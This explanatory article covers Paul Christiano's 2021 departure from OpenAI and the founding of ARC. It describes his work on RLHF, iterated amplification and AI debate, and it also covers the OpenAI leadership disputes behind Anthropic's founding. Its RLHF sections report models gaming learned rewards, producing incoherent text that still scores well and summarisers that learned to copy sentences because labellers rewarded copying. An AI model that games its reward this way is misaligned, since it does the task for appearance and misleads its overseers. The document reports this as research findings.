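# Paul Christiano's departure from OpenAI in 2021 and the founding of the Alignment Research Center

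## Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. He joined the AI company OpenAI in 2017, later led its language model alignment team, and left at the end of January 2021. That April he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research on alignment. Several of his colleagues left OpenAI around the same time to found another AI company, Anthropic, but Christiano has said he left mainly to return to theory.

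In his biography for MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, Christiano writes that he took a PhD at UC Berkeley in statistical learning theory (roughly, the mathematics of how well a program can learn from data). He finished in 2017, went to OpenAI, and spent most of the next four years on experiments. In 2023 he told TIME that theoretical research was his natural strength, but that he had turned to experiments because experimental work on alignment was still undeveloped, and at OpenAI he could help get it started and put some very basic methods into practice.

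### What he meant by alignment

Christiano's definition of alignment is narrower than some others. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He has since called this "intent alignment", including in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP.

The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an AI assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned. Knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. He preferred this narrow definition because broader ones include problems that he thought were much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

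He also admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought it a mistake to infer a system's motives directly from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that they are motivated by maximising it. He thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to define.

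Researchers work on alignment in two ways. Applied work means training and testing current models. Theoretical work, which Christiano also calls "conceptual", is done mainly on paper. A researcher proposes a method for training an AI, then looks for an argument that the method would fail. Christiano's best-known work at OpenAI is applied.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. This suits a game with a score. It suits scrambling an egg much less well, because nobody knows how to write down the score, and a crude substitute invites the program to pile up points without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI lab DeepMind, had the program learn the score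 from people. The method now goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three parts:

1. The program tries things out. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to assign rewards, so that the behaviour people prefer gets more.
3. The first program trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to get as much of this predicted reward as it can.

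All three run at once, so people keep judging new behaviour and the reward model keeps updating. The researchers found that this stopped the program from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The reward model has to turn rewards into predictions about what a person will choose. For this it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If clip A has a total reward of a and clip B a total reward of b, then

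P(person prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, it is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

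The paper cites a long line of earlier work on learning from human preferences. Its contribution was to make the idea work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. The team tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, hiding the true score from the program. The program learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, with people judging less than 1% of what it did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though it seems hard to write a reward for that behaviour by hand.

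### From games to language models

Games and robots were a convenient place to start because reinforcement learning already worked well there. Christiano told TIME that the next step was to adapt the method to more realistic models. This meant language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next.

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labellers now chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two clips, because reading the prompt takes time and each reading could yield more comparisons. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model's output drifted away from that of the original model. Without a constraint of this kind, a model trained to maximise reward ends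 up writing incoherent text that scores well.

For matching a style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the retrained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less smoothly. After 60,000 human judgements, the models had become what the paper calls "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the article and skipping the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. But they were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The models may therefore have learned to copy because labellers used this shortcut. This failure is mild in a summary, but the gap between reward and what people want still worried Christiano in September 2026, when he wrote in his *Personal statement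 on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that developers train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can".

A year after the GPT-2 paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using larger models in the style of GPT-3 and working much more closely with the labellers. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgements throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). In the 2019 experiments, labellers and researchers had agreed on summaries 46% of the time, but they were choosing among four texts, which makes agreement harder.

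People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

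### When people cannot judge the answer

RLHF depends on a person being able to tell which of two outputs is better. People can do this for a backflip or a summary of a short post, but they may not be able to for an economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Christiano described RLHF to TIME as "a very early and natural step" towards a solution, and in 2018 he was already working on two ideas for what might come after it.

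In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the results. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. Each improvement in the AI lets the person tackle slightly harder questions, without anyone having to judge a finished answer that is beyond them.

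There was little evidence for the method. Christiano and his co-authors tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The AI learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on the right answers, so the training loop at least worked. But the experiments could not show whether people can split up real questions in this way, as Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged.

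*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the other idea, debate. Two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person picks the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. The person only needs to follow the argument, rather than find the flaws unaided.

The method depends on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. "AI Safety via Debate" calls this an empirical question, but also gives a theoretical argument for the method's power. A judge limited to quick computations who checks answers directly can handle the class of problems that computer scientists call NP. If that judge instead watches two perfect debaters, the class grows to PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with limited turns. The paper's one experiment was much more modest. Two programs argued over which handwritten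 digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a third program, which acted as judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out that the original debate scheme assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps, which is infeasible in practice. They designed new rules under which a polynomial number is enough. Researchers are still studying debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

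### The team in late 2020

In *AMA* (2021), an online question session, Christiano said that he was left managing the alignment team when Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, left OpenAI. He said he would probably have returned to theory earlier otherwise. He did not say when Irving left. Irving still appears as an OpenAI author on the GPT-2 paper of September 2019, and Christiano appears as team lead in a footnote to the summarisation paper of September 2020, so the handover probably happened between the two.

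Christiano and the OpenAI Foundation describe his role differently. In his MATS biography, he writes that he "ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI". The Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, wrote when it appointed him to its board in September 2026 that he "led alignment research at OpenAI" from 2017 to 2021. Christiano's wording is safer because the Foundation's dates cover his whole time at OpenAI, but he joined fresh from a PhD and began managing the team only when Irving left.

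The team was called Reflection. In October 2020 Christiano advertised for new members in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, which is the best description of the team's work shortly before he left. The team had seven people and planned to hire one or two more, and about 70 others supplied the human input for training. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, which predicted the next word of internet text, but most customers wanted a model that would help them with something. Christiano thought this put the team in a good position, because alignment now mattered to the company's revenue and the researchers could work with a real system instead of speculative analogies.

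He divided the team's work roughly as follows:

- 20% went to applying basic alignment methods to the GPT-3 product.
- 60% went to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, in particular summarising texts longer than the human trainers had time to read. Weaker models that worked on short passages helped people oversee stronger models that worked on long ones, which is close in spirit to amplification.
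- 20% went to conceptual research on areas that no one knew how to oversee, together with experiments in which humans debated each other.

So conceptual research and the debate experiments shared a fifth of the team's effort. But Christiano thought the biggest open problem was in conceptual research: whether, and how, human overseers could use knowledge that a model had picked up in training.

He had wanted an applied team like this for its own sake. In the question session, he said there was a reasonable chance that alignment would not be especially hard and humanity would still fail at it by doing a poor job when it counted. He thought the best remedy was to have teams with practical experience of aligning the best current models. If alignment needed big new ideas, such teams would still have to test and adopt them.

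One commenter on the hiring post wanted to buy the best text predictor available, without OpenAI's notion of "helpfulness" getting in the way. Christiano replied that only a minority of GPT-3's uses called for pure text prediction. A more basic objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been pessimistic about aligning AI systems built with current methods. Yudkowsky had called the summarisation results "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems", and Christiano quoted this praise in the post. In the comments, Christiano added that Yudkowsky still considered the team "pretty doomed", because he thought its plan merely moved the most important difficulties into the part that was still vague. Christiano thought the approach might still work, and hoped that one side would eventually convince the other.

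## The exit in January 2021 and the reasons he gave

Christiano wrote in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, posted on 26 April 2021, that he had left OpenAI at the end of January. A forum commenter wrote on 30 January that Christiano had announced his departure the day before, which puts the announcement on 29 January.

Some reference sites have him leaving in October 2021. This can't be right, because by April he was already working full-time on ARC.

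No copy of the January announcement seems to be publicly available, so it is unclear what reasons, if any, he gave at the time. His earliest surviving explanation is from a question session he held on 30 April and 1 May, three months after he left and a few days after he announced ARC.

In the months between leaving OpenAI and announcing ARC, Christiano planned, did some theoretical research, set up the organisation and took time off. He was the only person in ARC when he announced it, so he had not left for a job at another company or to join colleagues who had already started something. This fits the explanation he later gave, but he might have spent those months in much the same way if he had fallen out with OpenAI.

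Christiano left about a month after a more prominent departure, that of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research. OpenAI had announced at the end of December 2020 that Amodei was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a new project, which became Anthropic. Questions about why Christiano left were therefore also, at least in part, questions about what was happening at OpenAI.

### Theory as the main reason

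One participant in the question session said that several people seemed to have left OpenAI at around the same time as Christiano. The participant asked whether there was a reason he could share, and whether people interested in alignment should still apply to work there.

Christiano gave only his own reasons for leaving because he was reluctant to speak for the others. He said he left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical issues in alignment. He had generally expected to return to this work eventually, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for it, for "a variety of reasons".

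At OpenAI, conceptual research had been only a small part of his team's work. Leaving let him do it full-time.

Christiano gave these reasons after the fact, but his other answers in the session make it plausible that he had long expected to return to theory. He said he had mostly trained as a theorist as an undergraduate and learned machine learning only when he started graduate school. Asked which work he was proudest of, he named both making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, and a series of theoretical ideas. The series began with "approval-directed agents", AI systems that choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. It continued through iterated amplification and a clear picture of amplification's limits to the project he was now starting. His favourite of his own blog posts was the one on approval-directed agents, which he wrote before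 he joined OpenAI. He had therefore begun this theoretical work before the job and continued it while he was there.

He had done both kinds of research, and he also said that machine learning involves a lot of jumping between tasks and managing one's attention, while theory depends more on following one line of reasoning for a long time and having a clever idea. Running a team of seven presumably left him little time for that kind of sustained reasoning. He thought the two took fairly similar skills, and that his experience with real systems had made him better at theory about them because he had more sense of which assumptions were reasonable. But he also thought he would have been better at either one if he had stuck to it.

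Christiano was also unusually hopeful about theory. He thought there was about a 50% chance that someone could develop an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for aligning powerful AI systems, and he called this his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He said most of his community thought this was unlikely but were still excited for him to try. In an answer about neglected research areas, he also complained that people "just don't do much theoretical work on ML alignment". These views would have given him a good reason to leave a job that mostly involved something else, and a stronger one than his colleagues had, since they thought the odds were worse.

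Christiano didn't say what his "variety of reasons" were, but some of his other answers suggest a fairly mundane explanation. He thought that work on aligning large systems benefits from "some connection to customers and resources", which a company like OpenAI has and a university mostly doesn't. Theory done on paper needs much less of either. He also said that joining a team matters mainly for people who want mentorship or a collaborative project, and matters less for someone who already knows what to work on and can do it alone. By 2021 he was in that position. This is only a guess, and his reasons could have included a complaint about the company.

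### Why he hadn't gone earlier

Geoffrey Irving's departure had already delayed Christiano's return to theory. Irving had led the Reflection team before Christiano, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, and later led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

Irving had probably left by September 2020. If his departure delayed Christiano's return to theory, then Christiano probably wanted to return before Amodei's group announced in December 2020 that it was leaving. The group's departure could then have affected when he left, but it wouldn't have given him the idea of returning to theory.

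Christiano said only that he would "likely" have moved earlier, and he said it in hindsight. He didn't say whether he would have left OpenAI or just changed roles there, though his view that OpenAI wasn't the best place for theory makes leaving more likely.

### Why he left in January

Christiano said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as others, although there were also "multiple important coincidences". He didn't say what the coincidences were, but he described two ways the other departures affected him.

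One reason Christiano gave for leaving was that many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone. That made staying less useful to him and talking to people outside the company more useful. He didn't explain why he couldn't stay and also talk to outsiders, but someone who works at one AI company usually can't talk freely about its unpublished research with people at another.

His working habits suggest that this mattered quite a lot. He told the session that he kept up with research mostly by word of mouth, because he knew the authors or because someone sent him a paper or posted it in a Slack channel he was on. He rarely got much from browsing new papers, and he thought one-to-one conversations with researchers and practitioners were far more valuable than writing for a wide audience. An employer is much less useful to someone who works this way once his usual conversation partners have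 left. However, he also said he had been keeping up with research less well since leaving.

For this reason, Christiano mentioned only the practical effect of his colleagues leaving, which is compatible with almost any view of OpenAI. He could have followed them out because he shared their objections to the company, or just because he liked working with them.

The departures had also led to what he called "a lot of safety-relevant shakeups" inside OpenAI. He gave no details, but OpenAI announced one change in its notice about Amodei's departure. It wrote that making AI safer was a company-wide priority and a key part of a new role for Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer.

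Christiano wasn't sure whether an upheaval like this made it an unusually good or an unusually bad time to change the management of his own team. If the company is already rearranging its safety work, one more change may cause little extra disruption, and a new manager can settle in along with everyone else. But a team may most need a familiar manager when everything around it is changing. Christiano said it had felt like an unusually good time, though he added that this might have been a rationalisation. The timing is probably the weakest of his reasons, and he more or less said so.

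### What he told TIME two years later

In 2023, TIME asked Christiano why he had left OpenAI, and this time he ranked his reasons. Returning to theoretical research was "definitely the biggest thing". The exact timing also had to do with collaborators leaving to found Anthropic, which had not yet been announced when he answered the question in 2021. As before, he said their departure gave him more reason to work with people outside OpenAI and less reason to talk to people inside it. He had also thought "a little bit" about influence on policy.

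The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Question session, 2021 | TIME, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to theory | The main reason | The main reason |
| Why he had done applied work | To help get an applied alignment effort going | The same, and theory was his natural strength |
| Colleagues leaving | Affected the timing | Affected the timing; he names Anthropic |
| Having to manage the team | Delayed his return to theory | No mention |
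| Upheaval at OpenAI | Felt like a good time to hand over | No mention |
| Influence on policy | No mention as a reason for leaving | A minor reason |

Christiano gave the same main reason in 2021 and 2023, and described the effect of his colleagues' departure in almost the same way. This makes it less likely that he made up the explanation in 2021 to get through an awkward question. But both accounts come from him, so the second shows only that he was consistent. The 2023 version leaves out some points, which probably doesn't mean much because TIME condensed and edited the interview.

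Christiano gave TIME a new reason, which concerned policy. When asked how it would help to have more people outside the labs, he said that labs would eventually need external pressure to adopt responsible policies. He thought it would be valuable to involve people whom others did not see as "lab partisans". If an OpenAI employee calls for rules on AI companies, listeners will wonder whether the rules suit OpenAI, even if the employee is sincere. Someone at an independent nonprofit has less of this problem.

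He was already thinking along these lines in 2021, though he didn't give this as a reason for leaving. When someone in the question session asked how ARC would make a difference, one of the ways he mentioned was advising people who were trying to pressure labs to take alignment seriously.

Of the reasons he gave, policy comes closest to a criticism of OpenAI, because it implies that labs can't be relied on to behave responsibly without outside pressure. But he was talking about labs in general, and would presumably have said the same about DeepMind. He also made clear that policy played only a small part in his decision.

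### Why he thought labs needed the work he was leaving

Christiano still valued applied work after leaving it for theory. In the question session he called strong applied alignment teams "an unusually unambiguous good thing". He said such teams would guard against failure through poor execution and also build up "social capital". He didn't elaborate, but presumably a company is more likely to listen to a team's safety concerns if that team has made the company's products work better.

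Christiano's worry about poor execution came from how he thought things might go wrong. Asked to suppose that AI had caused human extinction and to explain why, he described a slow failure. His best guess was that developers would not really be using the best methods available, and that AI systems' long-term predictions would fail to reflect the chance of a general collapse. People would fix the pretty obvious problems. The remaining problems would still be fairly obvious, but not quite obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently, and the situation would gradually get out of control while everyone was yelling about it.

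The COVID-19 pandemic had made him more worried about this sort of failure. He had thought there was a moderate chance that society would be exceptionally competent once a problem was doing huge damage and had many people's attention. Instead, he thought the response was about as good as usual for a new challenge. He came away expecting somewhat more disasters of this slow kind, and more disasters overall.

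Another participant asked which AI safety research had reduced the risk of catastrophe. Christiano answered by imagining that a huge amount of computing power suddenly became available and AI systems became dangerous much sooner than anyone had planned for. He thought the leading labs would then want something like RLHF, using the best evaluations they could find, and that it would probably help directly that people inside the labs already knew these methods. He also expected a lot to depend on who was on the alignment teams and how the labs were governed.

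This explains how he could leave and still want others to work there. In a sudden emergency, a lab would have to rely mostly on the methods and people it already had. A theorist outside the lab might eventually find something better, but someone inside would still have to make it work.

### The handover to Jan Leike

When asked about leaving, Christiano said his old team still existed under Jan Leike and that OpenAI now had some other similar efforts. Leike was an obvious successor because he was second author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which he had worked on at DeepMind while Christiano was at OpenAI.

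Jan Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling, then joined OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Recursive reward modelling uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. It addresses the same difficulty as amplification, so Leike, the new head of the team, had spent years on much the same problems as Christiano.

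It isn't clear whether Christiano and Leike overlapped at OpenAI, or whether Christiano waited to leave until he had a successor. In the forum discussion of the departures, one commenter from outside the company had become more inclined to think that OpenAI was making AI risk worse, and said the biggest uncertainty was what would happen to Christiano and his team. Another asked what alignment research was left at OpenAI. Someone replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

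Leike stayed for more than three years. By July 2023 he was co-leading a new "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In May 2024 both left within days of each other. Leike said publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time before they reached a breaking point.

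Leike's account exposes a weakness in the case for applied teams inside companies. A team may know how to align the company's models and still fail to persuade the company to spend enough time and money on it. His account doesn't show that Christiano had misjudged the team in 2021, because Leike was describing a later period, when OpenAI was selling far more products.

### His advice to people thinking of applying

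Christiano gave a cautious yes to the second part of the question. He said that he knew less about what was happening at OpenAI than he had a few months before, and that people might want to defer to those still there. From the outside, he still "tentatively" felt pretty enthusiastic about its applied alignment work. OpenAI still seemed to him a good place to go for anyone excited about that kind of work.

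He also thought it reasonable to consider DeepMind and Google, and ARC for people who would be a good fit there. He suspected that more groups would do good applied alignment work in the future. So he was recommending a type of job that people could do at OpenAI or several other places, and he didn't say whether OpenAI as a whole was good for the world.

Elsewhere in the session, someone asked Christiano how the growth of alignment research compared with the growth of AI research in general. He said he was "speculating wildly", but thought that alignment's share might grow until the whole field reached something like the levels at OpenAI and DeepMind. He evidently saw these two labs as ahead of the rest of the field, which was a fairly favourable view of how seriously OpenAI took alignment.

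There is an obvious objection to sending people to OpenAI. If a company is building a technology that could be catastrophic, then good researchers who join it may help it to go faster, even if they only work on safety. Christiano came close to making this objection himself. One participant asked him to imagine that a century from now it was clear that his research had been bad for the world, and to say what had happened. Two of his suggestions apply directly to alignment work inside companies:

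- His work might give irresponsible projects "social cover", by letting them claim to contribute to alignment. It would then be harder for others to stop them.
- Alignment methods might bring dangerous AI forward. Developers might need such methods to build any AI with a big impact, or might invest more because the methods promise to make AI profitable.

The second possibility is uncomfortably close to the pitch in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* that alignment mattered to OpenAI's revenue. If fixing a model's misalignment improves the product, the company has a reason to pay for alignment research, but it also earns more to spend on building the next model.

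Christiano replied mainly that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of a very large effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that people would regret not having done if AI arrived sooner. He felt comfortable with that tradeoff unless alignment work wasn't helping much, in which case he had more important reasons to stop.

One commenter broadly agreed with Christiano but thought he was underestimating his own side's influence on AI progress. The commenter argued that if people worried about AI safety are right about where AI is heading, and most of the field is wrong, they may be able to speed up AI far more than their share of the field would suggest. This seems fair, because Christiano's comparison counts people, and a few people with a commercially useful idea can have an effect out of proportion to their number. It seems especially fair for RLHF,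 which later became a standard part of how companies turn language models into products. Neither Christiano nor the commenter tried to estimate how much alignment research had sped up AI.

### What he said and what others have concluded

In May 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Links For May* said that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers, including Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jack Clark, had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons". It also linked to Christiano's question session, where he had already given his own reasons. The blogger disclosed that he knew Christiano personally and warned that he had not checked every link. He wrote that Amodei was working with a nonprofit called the Cooperative AI Foundation and did not mention Anthropic, which suggests how little outsiders knew.

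Christiano says that the others' departure changed what he would gain by staying at OpenAI, and that he then left to do something else. Grouping him with the others makes it look instead as if he took part in a joint walkout.

Across the question session and the TIME interview, Christiano gave one main reason for leaving and several lesser ones, none of which was a quarrel. Some people have summarised his account as saying that he had no dispute with OpenAI, but he didn't say that in either. Nobody asked him whether he had disagreed with the company's leadership, and he didn't bring it up.

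Understandably, people infer that there was no dispute. He left mainly to do a particular kind of research, and he thought well of the team he had left. He also encouraged others to apply, which people who leave a company in anger don't usually do. Leike's resignation shows that a departing head of alignment could openly say he disagreed with the leadership, at least by 2024.

But the inference depends partly on what Christiano left out. He said that theory was "largely" the reason, which allows for other reasons. He never explained why OpenAI wasn't the best place for theory, and he declined to discuss why his colleagues had left, which is where a disagreement would most likely have come up. He could also have disagreed with the leadership about many things and still have left mainly to work on theory. It is safer to say that he did not give a dispute as a reason for leaving than that he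 denied having one.

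## The departures that founded Anthropic, and how his differed

### The exits from December 2020 to May 2021

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, a month before Christiano announced his own. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of OpenAI's research with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI (2020) wrote that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on product development and more on research.

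Both sides were friendly in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Amodei and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new group for years to come. Amodei had told coworkers earlier that month that he was proud of their work together and that OpenAI would do great things. He said they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

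The remark about products does hint at a difference. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, access to GPT-3, that year. In the same notice, it said it was reorganising to bring research, product and safety closer together. Amodei's group planned to do less product work just as OpenAI was tying its research more closely to products.

Jack Clark and Chris Olah soon announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Over the next few weeks, people on an online forum pieced together a longer list, partly from LinkedIn profiles. It included Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann and Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell apparently left in January and February. At least one person on the list had left separately, for a project of his own.

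The new company, Anthropic, announced itself on 28 May 2021, about a month after Christiano announced ARC. It had raised $124 million in a Series A, a start-up's first large investment round, for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

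Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but that its goal was to build more capable AI systems and then deploy them. The announcement implied that Anthropic would probably end up competing with OpenAI.

Accounts differ on how many people left to found the company. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the two Amodeis and at least nine others. Daniela Amodei later spoke of an original team of seven. The larger number probably includes people who joined in the first few months.

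### What the founders said about leaving

The founders' explanations for leaving OpenAI have become much harsher over time. Dario Amodei's earlier ones are about research, and his later ones are mostly about whether he could trust the company's leaders.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said the founders had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI research and safety. Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety". Scaling means making models larger and training them with more data and computing power. The founders thought scaling would be a big part of the path to AGI, so they wanted to do safety research with that in mind. They had been making this bet inside OpenAI, and eventually decided it would be better to have an organisation devoted entirely to it.

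Dario gave much the same answer at a conference in July 2023. According to the transcript in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said his group believed two things more strongly than most people at OpenAI did. They believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that developers would also need to work on alignment because scaling would not give a model the right values. He added that the people who believed this "really trusted each other".

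By early 2025 Amodei was openly criticising OpenAI's leaders. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that they had generally accepted the argument for scaling. Anthropic's founders had also concluded that if AI was going to matter as much as the trends suggested, it was very important to build it carefully, and they didn't feel that the leadership "was taking these things seriously". He declined to go into detail about why.

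He was blunter in an interview that The Decoder reported. He said that he had led the GPT-3 project, but that people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and when to release models. He added that working for someone whose "motivations are not sincere" would mean contributing to something bad.

Dario Amodei gave the clearest account of why he left OpenAI when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him in June 2026 what had really happened. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that there had been disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it had become hard to stay because he felt he couldn't trust the people he was working with, and he described "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Business Today (2026) also reported his remark that there was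 little point in arguing with someone you don't trust and whose vision you don't share.

Amodei may have been polite in 2020, when he was still negotiating his exit, and has since become freer to say what he thought all along. He may also have become harsher because he now runs OpenAI's main competitor, and Anthropic benefits if customers and potential recruits distrust OpenAI. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The best evidence that he distrusted Altman at the time comes from journalists who have reconstructed the quarrels of those years.

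### The quarrels inside OpenAI

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They found that Anthropic's founders left over safety concerns, but also over power, credit and old personal grievances.

Many of the quarrels involved Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now its president. Hagey and Jin describe a long series of them:

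- In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, and Amodei thought the way it happened was needlessly cruel.
- Later that year Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments. He had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.
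- In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job, which Amodei felt conflicted with the promise.
- Both Amodeis kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT models, even after Altman lobbied for him to be let in. Daniela offered to step down from leading the project rather than accept him.
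- In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of getting colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and he said that another executive had told him. Daniela called that executive in, who said she had no idea what he meant. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

Amodei presumably had incidents like the last of these in mind when he talked about dishonesty. If Hagey and Jin are right, his distrust of Altman goes back to at least early 2020, and he didn't invent it later to help market Anthropic.

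The same account shows why OpenAI's leaders may have found the Amodeis difficult. In November 2019 Altman made Dario vice-president of research and promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever got. He told the board that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in", which suggests Altman thought Dario had been doing so. A few months later, in a peer review, Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman called the review "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and at one point Brockman offered to withdraw it.

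Brockman also came to see openness as a core difference of principle between OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI was more open, and that Anthropic's founders were too inclined to keep important information among a few people. He remembered an argument about this in 2016 at the San Francisco house where the Amodeis lived with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé at the time, who ran a philanthropic organisation that took the dangers of AI seriously. Brockman had argued that developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky were wary of this, and Dario wanted to tell the government first on sensitive topics.

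Mira Murati, whose new role at OpenAI put her in charge of research, products and partnerships, defended the company's products in the December 2020 notice, arguing that they gave it experience with deploying models safely. Christiano argued for applied alignment work partly on the same grounds, since he thought it benefited from contact with customers. So selling products didn't by itself show that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety. Altman has been more restrained than Amodei in at least one public comment, saying he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company despite their differences.

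The journalist Karen Hao puts more weight on beliefs about catastrophe. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, she writes that Amodei and the other founders fundamentally disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, and his lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft, as a danger to humanity, not just ordinary executive scheming. According to Fortune (2025), Hao's book reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

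In his online notes, *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes a press report that the split from OpenAI followed differences over the company's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the split.

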